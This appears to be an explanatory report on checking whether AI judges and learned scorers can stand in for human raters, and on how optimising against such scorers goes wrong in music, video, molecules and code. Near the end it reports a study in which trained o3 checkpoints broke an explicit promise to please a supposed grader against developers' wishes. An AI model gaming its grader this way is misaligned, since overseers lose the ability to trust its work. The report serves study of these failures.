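3. It calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
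4. It subtracts an allowance from the rater's share, because human labels cost more. If the judge's share is still higher by more than chance would explain, the judge beats that rater.
5. It repeats this for every rater, with a stricter threshold because it is running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose there are 100 items. The judge and the first rater tie on 60, the judge is closer to the other raters on 18, and the first rater is closer on 22. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 78% and the rater's is 82%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge needs to beat 62%, and its lead of 16 points is enough because it is 2.5 times the standard error of 6.3 points. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge needs to beat 72%, and its lead of 6 points could easily be luck.

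With this allowance, a judge can count as beating a rater who did slightly better. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for casual online workers or any group whose members often disagree. In their experiments with ten datasets, nearly every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

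In the dataset closest to preference training, experts compared two chatbot conversations. None of the six models tested, all since surpassed, passed at first on this dataset. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 66%. A developer might have concluded from those two numbers alone that GPT-4o could replace an expert.

A poor judge can also pass the test if one label is very common. In one dataset, three experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed on consistency, although its scores across all four qualities in the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight and testing each quality separately.

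The test also makes a judge look better when the human raters are careless, so a team should report how well its raters agree. A team with only one expert can use a variant that measures whether the judge or a non-expert comes closer to the expert's labels. This would suit a drug project with one senior chemist, but a good result would show only that the judge is a better substitute for the expert than the non-experts are.

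A judge that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score on the test. Matching the majority is a sensible goal when judging whether motion looks natural, but for music it would reward a judge that ignored every minority taste.

### A verdict that turned on the allowance

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used the test on a judge of AI code reviewers. Each reviewer comments on a code change known to contain a bug. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether each comment identifies the bug, makes another valid point or is noise.

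Two engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments from one AI reviewer. The judge matched the majority label on 71.7% of the comments, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Pairs of experts agreed with each other on 48% to 75% of the comments.

| Allowance | Experts the judge beat |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

The team concluded that the judge could justifiably replace an expert at an allowance of 0.3 or more, because labelling these comments is slow and difficult. At 0.2, the value Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts, the judge did not beat any expert. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if a team gives good reasons, but the reasons are more convincing if the team sets the allowance before it sees the result. An allowance of 0.5 is also very lenient, since the judge could count as beating an expert who was ahead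 of it by nearly 50 percentage points.

Pereira and colleagues argue that 60 comments were enough, because the result stopped changing once random subsets reached about 50. But any two subsets of 50 drawn from the same 60 comments share at least 40, so the result would have stopped changing anyway. The benchmark also relies on bug descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a judge model from the same family may favour comments phrased like those descriptions.

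The team checked its conclusions with two more judges. The three judges' ratings of the comments varied widely. GPT-5.4 rated 96% of one reviewer's comments useful, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ratings also depended on the prompt. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of another reviewer's comments useful with the standard prompt, but only 53% with one meant to be lenient.

The judges agreed much more closely on which method was better. Whichever of the three judges was used, each of the four models tested found more of the known bugs when it went back over its own review. A developer can therefore trust a comparison made with one judge more than any single percentage, as long as the judge's errors don't favour one method.

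### An allowance based on disagreement

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) revises the original test so that the allowance depends on how much the raters disagree. It also drops the requirement that the same people label every item, which large rating projects rarely meet.

The program draws three human labels for each item and measures how well they agree beyond chance. It then replaces one of the three with the AI judge's label and measures agreement again. It repeats this with many random samples of items and labels. The judge passes if agreement almost never falls by more than a tenth of the raters' disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04.

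The test allows too large a drop in agreement when people hardly agree with each other. Three raters form three pairs, and replacing one rater with random answers leaves only one pair that agrees beyond chance, so average agreement falls by about two-thirds. If human agreement is 0.20, the drop is 0.13, more than the 0.08 allowed. If human agreement is 0.05, the drop is only 0.03 and the test allows 0.095, so a judge that answers at random can pass. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

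Agreement fell below that level in several datasets of people's preferences between generated outputs. It was 0.01 for synthetic speech, 0.04 for videos and 0.12 for one set of images. Agreement among the Novartis chemists, at 0.32 to 0.40, would be above that level, and agreement among the raters of human motion would be well above it.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the dataset-model combinations passed with a standard prompt. The figure rose to 47% when the team counted each model's best prompt, although trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. One dataset of pictures had known correct answers, so the team could check the test itself. Of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

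### A validation that failed

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) set their standard for success in advance and reported missing it. Their tool looks for evidence that somebody has checked a code change, such as a test of the function that was changed. An AI model judges three of the four kinds of evidence, and a fixed rule decides the fourth.

Two raters independently labelled 25 code changes, then settled their differences in discussion with the tool's main developer. The tool had to match human labels at least 80% of the time on each kind of evidence, and the raters had to agree with each other with a kappa of at least 0.61. The table shows how often the tool matched each set of labels.

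| Evidence | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Settled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change meets its stated requirement | 8% | 28% | 4% |
| A test covers the whole system's behaviour | 8% | 44% | 32% |
| A test covers connections between parts | 48% | 72% | 60% |
| A test covers the changed code (fixed rule) | 32% | 52% | 44% |

The raters agreed little with one another (kappa = 0.154). The fixed rule gave the same verdict every time the researchers reran it, while the AI model's verdicts changed in 26% to 39% of cases. Despite this consistency, the rule matched fewer than half of the settled human labels.

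These results show that the tool disagrees with these raters, but not that it is inaccurate. When two raters give an item different labels, a proxy can match at most one of them. If the raters agree on a fraction *a* of the items, a proxy can match at most (1 + *a*)/2 of their original labels, averaged across the two raters. If chance agreement were 35%, a kappa of 0.154 would mean that the raters agreed on about 45% of items, and even a perfect proxy would match only about 73% of their labels. The settled labels don't have this limit, but the tool's developer helped decide them.

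Unreliable labels also make it impossible to correct the tool, because any correction depends on the size of its average error, which here depends on which labels the team trusts. VeeReview found that changes by AI agents came with matching evidence more often than people's changes did, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Measured against the settled labels, the tool's errors favoured the agents by about 20 points, which could explain the whole difference, but measured against the first rater's labels, they favoured people by one point.

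Dautovi and Wu could still compare the AI model with the fixed rule, which ignores how a change is described. Agents linked their changes to a reported issue more often than people did. After they adjusted for these links, the presence of tests and the size of the change, the rule showed no clear difference between agents and people, but the AI model still scored agents 7 to 11 points higher. The model may have been responding partly to presentation, although the rule and the model also checked different things.

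### Questions with more than one right answer

Raters can disagree without making mistakes. Suppose two listeners both think that "A is better" and "it's a tie" are reasonable answers about a pair of melodies. If the form allows only one answer, the first may choose A and the second a tie. They appear to disagree, and an AI judge that chooses A matches only half of the ratings.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forms that make raters choose one answer with forms that let them mark every answer they would accept. When the instructions leave room for interpretation, a single forced choice captures less information. Two raters who would accept the same two answers may choose different ones if they can pick only one. If they can mark both, the judge's choice of either answer will be acceptable to both raters. However, a judge scores higher when raters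 accept more answers, even if its choices are no better. If raters accept two of three possible answers on average, a judge that picks at random will be right 67% of the time.

A simpler approach is to report accuracy separately for items the raters agree on. In the study of code changes, two people labelled the same 100 changes and agreed on 76. The language models gave the agreed reason for 84% to 87% of those, while a set of keyword rules did so for 57%. The agreed items are probably easier than the rest, so these figures overstate the accuracy of both methods. But they show which method is better without anyone having to decide which person was right about the other 24.

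METR divided its average by the acceptance rate for human work. This can make an average fairer, but it can't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

### When outcomes can replace judgment

When people's judgment stands in for some other outcome, such as whether a molecule works, laboratory tests can show whether the judgment was right.

Matching experts can be the wrong goal. Suppose chemists correctly predict a yes-or-no result for 70% of molecules. A scorer that copies them agrees with them on every molecule, but it is also right only 70% of the time. A scorer that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on only 66%. A team that chose the scorer that agreed more with the chemists would therefore choose the less accurate one.

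Outcomes may take years to appear, and a team sees them only for the options it pursued. If chemists reject a molecule, nobody makes it, so nobody learns whether the rejection was a mistake. A team that wants to check its chemists' taste has to make and test some of the molecules they turned down.

An outcome may also cover only part of what people want. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write whole programs, then based 80% of the final score on tests and 20% on a code review, done largely by an AI model. The review looked for problems that tests miss, such as forbidden software libraries or programs that exploit gaps in the tests. On the hardest tasks, one agent scored 36 out of 100 on the tests but 94 on the review. Its final score of 47 depends on the 80–20 split, which is a human judgment.

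### How long code survives

Published studies disagree about whether code from AI agents survives unchanged for longer than people's code after a project accepts it, even though survival seems like an objective outcome. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the way researchers measure survival could explain the disagreement. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and varied nine choices, including whether to count lines or whole changes and whether renaming a variable counts as a modification. Their main comparison consisted of 88 analyses.

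Code from agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the researchers' analysis choices hardly affected the direction of this result. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on those choices. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did once the researchers allowed for lines from the same project changing together, no more than after they shuffled the labels. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

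One decision can change many lines. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Counting these as 128 separate pieces of evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. Dautovi and Wu had the same problem with their verdicts. Margins of error that treated each verdict as independent were 1.8 to 7.3 times too narrow.

Survival is also an uncertain sign of code quality. Programmers may change a line because it is wrong or because they are adding a feature, and they may leave bad code in place because nobody uses it. Researchers therefore have to classify the reasons for changes, which itself requires judgment. The keyword rules counted the commit that restyled Devin's lines as a repair because its message began with "fix:", but two of the three language models classed it as an improvement to working code.

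Programmers appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the reasons were classified by keyword rules. With language models' labels, corrected for classification errors, the estimated share of modifications that repaired a defect was about a quarter for every group. These results are discouraging for a developer who wants to use code survival as a training signal, because the reward for a line could depend more on the measurement than on the code.

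### Grading a model with the proxy that trained it

When a team trains a model to raise a score, a higher score shows that the training worked, but not that the outputs are better. MotionCritic's developers warned against using the same score for both training and evaluation.

A proxy's score for an output combines the output's real quality with the proxy's error. Training favours outputs with high scores, which tend to have both better quality and errors in their favour. For example, suppose quality and error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 outputs. On average, the chosen output scores 2.5 points above the mean, but only 1.25 of those points come from quality and the rest come from error.

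A second proxy whose errors were unrelated to the first's would show a gain of about 1.25, the true improvement. If the two proxies' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would show a gain of 1.9. Using a different scorer therefore helps less if both were trained on the same labels, or if both are AI judges with similar tendencies. People can also share a proxy's errors if they use the same rubric or answer only the questions the proxy was built to answer.

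A team can also overfit its test without training on it, by using it to choose among many scorers. If the team tries 20 scorers on the same 100 pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 80%, the best will appear to be about 87% accurate, provided their mistakes are unrelated. A second set of labels, kept unused until the team has chosen, would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen scorer's accuracy.

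## What happens when the scored models change

A validation test shows how well a proxy scores the outputs a team had at the time. Training a model against the proxy then shifts the model's outputs towards whatever scores highest, and developers release new generators whose outputs differ from anything the proxy learned from. In both cases, the proxy scores outputs nobody has tested it on.

Random error slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 outputs, half of the gain in score was a gain in quality, and choosing from more outputs would not change that share. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse on outputs unlike those the scorer learned from. Suppose a scorer has learned from ordinary animation that steadier clips look better. The steadiest ordinary clip may well be the best one, but a generator could also produce a still picture,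 which is steadier than any of them.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality rises and then falls as a model trains against a proxy. Tracing this curve with human votes would have cost too much, so the team used a large scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller scorers on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the small scorers and tracked how the large one scored the results.

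Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The large scorer's verdict followed

best-of-N sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of 16 answers gives a d of 1.35 and a gain of 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d reaches α/(2β), or 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, a wider search gives worse results. Nearly 80% of the possible gain had come from the first 16 answers.

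The best-of-N formula, derived from searches of up to 1,000 answers, still held at 60,000. Larger scorers and more comparisons both raised the quality a model could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance.

These curves are based on a large scorer that stood in for people. Its scores didn't vary with fatigue or contradict each other, as people's can. It was also the same type of model as the small scorers, so it may have shared some of their errors. People might have noticed a decline sooner.

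*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of people's. Dropping the separate scorer therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it either, and may have made it worse.

The other extension concerns the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, no method can gain more than

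σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among the original model's outputs, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that could answer a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1%, 500 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.2σ. Collecting a hundred times as many, or 50,000, raises that limit by about 70%, to 3.7σ.

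A team with few expert labels can also use the formula to estimate how far it should let its model drift. With 500 comparisons and a p of 1%, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 2.4, which is about the divergence from picking the best of 29 outputs. With 50,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 6.9, which corresponds to picking the best of about 2,700. Nobody knows p for a real task, so these numbers are only a guide.

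In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a scorer with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, a curve that explained 99% of the variation for the smallest scorer. Growth in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest scorer when the labels were noisy. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

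### A music scorer from 17,500 human-rated pairs

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed one scorer through both kinds of change. TuneJury is a small network, built on existing audio and text models, that gives each music clip a single score. It learned from 17,554 pairs of clips in four public collections, with no AI labels. Most of the pairs came from crowdworkers' comparisons, and some came from votes on Music Arena. One collection had only ratings by professional musicians, so the team paired songs whose ratings clearly differed.

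On 2,035 held-out pairs, the scorer picked the clip people preferred 71% of the time. Its accuracy depended heavily on the gap between the two scores. Four of the ten equal-sized groups show the pattern:

| Gap between the scores | Accuracy the scorer predicted | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | 52% | 46% |
| 0.73 to 0.95 | 70% | 71% |
| 1.67 to 2.64 | 88% | 81% |
| Above 2.64 | 97% | 97% |

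A team that filters data can therefore keep the pairs with large gaps and ignore the rest. The 97% figure somewhat overstates how good the scorer is, because the widest gaps came mainly from pairs built to be easy. Accuracy on those pairs was 91% overall, compared with 67% on the largest crowdsourced collection.

### Three ways to optimise against it

Kim and colleagues used the finished scorer in three ways. First, they used it for best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 clips per request. Second, they used a method called DITTO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from so that the finished clip scores higher. Third, they had a generator make 900 clips and trained it on the 90 that scored highest.

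To look for side effects, they also measured each set's distance from 706 recordings (lower means more similar) and used CLAP scores to measure how well each set fit the description.

| Method and generator | TuneJury score | Distance from recordings | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, MusicGen-large | 0.39 → 1.37 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.386 → 0.392 |
| Best of 32, ACE-Step | −0.75 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 2.83 | 0.139 → 0.204 |
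| Adjusted noise, TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| Adjusted noise, SAO-small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| Training on the top tenth, slow | −0.26 → −0.10 | 1.76 → 2.05 | 0.092 → 0.111 |
| Training on the top tenth, fast | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

SAO-small's score rose with adjusted noise, but both other measures got worse. TangoFlux improved on all three, probably because it started from a much lower score and had obvious faults to fix. Training on the top tenth raised the score and the CLAP score but moved the music away from the recordings, and faster training moved it further away.

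Repeating that training made the generator worse even by TuneJury's own score. The average fell from −0.10 after one slow round to −0.22 after two and −0.43 after three, which was below the generator's starting average. Each round used clips from a generator that the previous round had already narrowed.

Kim and colleagues interpret the conflict between the measures as over-optimisation, and also as evidence that TuneJury has captured a real preference. The evidence for a real preference is weak, since a scorer with arbitrary quirks could also push music away from recordings. Over-optimisation is uncertain too, because nobody listened to the results. When Ziv and colleagues trained music generators on three rewards, the distance from recordings more than doubled and listeners still preferred the new music. SAO-small's results also come from only 30 requests, and its CLAP score barely moved.

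### When new generators arrive

TuneJury's training votes ended in January 2026. Its accuracy was 72% on Music Arena votes from before then, but 54%, barely better than chance, on 799 votes from February and March. The scorer that Ma and colleagues had trained with 110,000 pseudo-labels also became less accurate, falling from 73% to 56%.

Four of the eleven generators in the new votes had not appeared in training. TuneJury overrated one of them, ACE-Step, scoring its clip higher in 74% of the pairs where people preferred the other clip. Large score gaps also no longer reliably indicated which clip people preferred. For gaps above 1.2, TuneJury's accuracy was only 62% on the new votes, compared with more than 80% on the original test pairs.

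If a scorer rates everything from one generator too high, a team can subtract a constant. Kim and colleagues call this anchor calibration. It keeps the trained scorer and changes only the prediction:

P(A beats B) = σ((s_A − b_A) − (s_B − b_B))

where b is a correction for the generator that made the clip. One familiar generator keeps a b of 0, and a few new votes determine the others. Suppose a clip from a new generator scores 1.5 and a familiar one scores 1.0. If the new generator's correction is 0.8, its clip drops to 0.7 and loses.

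On held-out votes from February and March, accuracy rose from 55% without calibration to 57% with 10 new votes, 58% with 30 and about 60% with 100. A scorer retrained with 250 new votes also reached 57%, which is the basis for the claim that calibration needs 25 times less data. That ratio is shaky because the test had only 299 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly six points. The retrained scorer was also a weak baseline, since it learned from only 571 older votes plus the new ones, not from the full 17,554 pairs.

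The corrections did not carry over to the next month. On votes from April, TuneJury was right 64% of the time without calibration. Corrections fitted on 30 votes from February and March lowered that to 61%, and even corrections fitted on April's own votes didn't help. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible for any scorer to avoid. In April, 35% of votes were ties or "both bad", which suggests the generators had become harder to tell apart.

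Calibration solves only one of the two problems. It shifts the scores of all clips from a generator by the same amount, so it can't change which of that generator's clips scores highest. A developer who trains a single generator against TuneJury gets the same top-scoring clips with or without calibration, including any that exploit TuneJury's errors.

### Rewards that prefer a frozen picture

A still picture scores best for steadiness, and this failure occurs in practice. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that change a video on request, for instance by giving a walking person different clothes. The person should keep walking. The team made three damaged copies of each of 120 edited videos, keeping the length the same. One copy showed every second frame twice, one showed every fourth frame four times, and one repeated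 the first frame throughout.

They then scored all four versions with a combination of computed measures for fit to the request, similarity to the source video and consistency over time. In 97% of cases, a damaged copy scored highest, mainly because of the consistency measure, which checks how similar neighbouring frames are. It averaged 0.87 for the original edits and a perfect 1.00 for the frozen copies.

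Two scorers trained on human judgments of video, VideoScore and VideoReward, ranked a damaged copy first in 80% and 76% of cases. Random scores would do so in 75% of cases, because three of the four versions were damaged. The overall scores therefore mostly failed to register the damage, rather than favoring it. VideoReward's separate score for motion quality was biased toward damaged copies, ranking one first in 98% of cases. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, detected the fully frozen copies but gave the mildest damage a slightly higher average (5.38 out of 7) than the originals (5.29).

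Twenty-five human raters cast 500 votes on 100 pairs, five per pair. Leaving out answers of "about the same", they preferred the original to the mildest damage in 96% of votes and to the stronger damage in 98%. In every vote, they also rejected copies whose movement came from a different video. On the 90 pairs with a damaged or faked version, the combined measures matched the majority vote 32% of the time, VideoScore 46% and VideoReward 53%.

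The weakness became visible when the team fine-tuned a video editor against the combined measures. Motion fell by 61% in the clips that had real movement to begin with, while the measured fit to the request improved. Using the measures to pick the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss, presumably because few of those outputs were frozen clips. The effect also depended on the generator. Training a second one against the same combination increased motion by 19%, while training it against VideoScore cut motion by 42%.

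### Repairing the reward

Li and colleagues started from their own learned scorer and made three changes. First, they added the difference between each frame and the next as an input. Second, they trained the scorer to rate original edits above both damaged copies and copies in which every frame jitters at random. Third, they added a penalty that kept its ratings of ordinary edits close to those of the original scorer. The training pairs needed no new votes, since a program can damage a video and the original is then known to be the better one.

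Removing one change at a time showed what each contributed:

| Version of the scorer | Detects mild damage | Rejects random jitter | Correlation with people's quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without jittered copies | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to the original scorer | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

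Without the jittered copies, the scorer learned only that more change between frames is better, which a generator could exploit as easily as a preference for steadiness. The full version never ranked a damaged copy first, and it preferred the original at least 91% of the time against three kinds of damage it had not trained on. It agreed with the majority of raters on 87% of the damaged or faked pairs. It was weakest, at 77%, on movement taken from another video.

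Fine-tuning against the repaired scorer barely changed motion on the first editor (up 1%) and raised it slightly on the second (up 9%). Both tests were small, since the significance level reported for the first editor corresponds to six clips and the second test used eight. The team also measured the amount of motion rather than asking people to judge the trained editors' videos, so another fault could have replaced the old one.

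### Molecules that please one scorer

Chemists met the same problem with programs that search for molecules a scorer predicts will be active. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, warned that such programs fail in ways the usual measures miss. In one experiment, they split a set of laboratory results in half and trained three scorers. The first was trained on one half and guided the search. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. As the search went on, the first scorer's ratings rose, while the other two scorers' ratings lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first scorer.

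Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, traced much of that gap to the scorers. They set aside a tenth of the molecules and compared the scorers on those and close variants, without running a search. The scores already differed for the highest-rated molecules. For one protein, molecules that the first scorer rated between 0.5 and 0.6 got less than 0.2 from the scorer trained on the other half. A search confined to ordinary molecules would therefore have produced a gap like the one that worried Renz and colleagues.

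The three data sets were noisy and small, with 667 to 842 molecules each, and one had only 40 active molecules. Several scorers can fit so little data equally well and still favour different molecules. When Langevin and colleagues built scorers that already agreed before the search, the gap during the search almost disappeared. But they also started the search from molecules like those the scorers were trained on, whereas the original experiment started from a random sample of a large database, so better scorers may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

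The molecules were still poor. Even when all three scorers rated them highly, some had long chains of sulphur atoms or the same ring repeated over and over, which no chemist would pursue. Agreement between the scorers showed only that the search had not exploited the quirks of a single scorer. They had all learned to predict activity but not to recognise a sensible molecule. Recent reviews such as *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* still list badly matched scores among the main risks of these programs.

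### Models that take the grader's side

Unlike a music generator that exploits TuneJury, a language model can know that something grades its work and act on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

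A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about what the grader and the developers prefer. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

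| Saved copy | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy followed the supposed grader in both cases, against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. On 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. In a separate experiment, the grader's supposed wishes shifted an open model's behaviour by 86 percentage points after it was trained to cheat on tests, up from 33 before the training.

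These results come mainly from one training run, and the released o3 had further training. They matter most for work that people cannot easily check. If a rater can see at once that an animated figure is floating, a model gains nothing by pleasing the grader at the viewer's expense. But when a rater has ten minutes to check 2,000 lines of code, a program that only looks right earns as much reward as a correct one, so a model that aims at the grader's verdict gains nothing extra by making the program correct. Ordinary tests may not reveal the difference, because the model can also do well on them by aiming at the grader's verdict.

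### Comparing the defences

Developers can stop training early, penalise drift, combine several scorers, or collect fresh human labels as the model changes. No study in this report compares all four with human raters on motion, music, molecules or code, so ranking them requires combining separate pieces of evidence.

If quality peaks and then falls, a team should stop the search at the peak, but the score doesn't show where that is, because it keeps rising. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping when ratings from a second scorer, trained on held-back data, no longer improve. This leaves fewer labels for the main scorer, which is a problem when there are only a few hundred. If the two scorers disagreed from the start, as Langevin and colleagues found, the warning may also reflect too little training data rather than a fault in the search. The MolSkill team instead stopped near the edge of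 the range of scores in its data. Tracking something the proxy doesn't measure can also help. MotionCritic's raters, for example, kept approving the results while a recognition program became worse at identifying the requested action.

The evidence for drift penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty raised the proxy's score, but not the actual quality, for a given amount of drift. It had the same effect as stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty also limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, and a small change in the wrong direction can be enough to exploit a scorer.

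Using several scorers helps when their errors differ. Suppose three scorers give clip A 3, 3 and 3, and clip B 8, 3 and 1. The average ranks B higher, but a cautious rule that uses the lowest score ranks A higher. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though one of the studies concludes that the methods did not eliminate it. Combining scorers doesn't help with a fault that all of them miss. A panel of the existing video scorers would have had little chance of catching mild freezing, and three activity models all gave good scores to absurd molecules.

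Fresh labels address the cause because they train the scorer on outputs it has misjudged. Gao and colleagues found that quadrupling the data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not improve them at all. Aouad and colleagues proved their limit for pairs chosen in advance, so labeling pairs chosen in response to the model's new outputs might do better. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in a 2017 experiment, their Pong player learned a lopsided game.

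The strongest before-and-after evidence is for the repaired video reward. The repair used people's votes to confirm a suspected fault and a program to make the training pairs. This works well where experts are scarce, but somebody has to suspect the fault first. Fresh labels can reveal faults nobody thought of, if raters can see them. People easily spotted the halting video, but hurried reviewers of a long program would miss the same faults in the new outputs as in the old ones.
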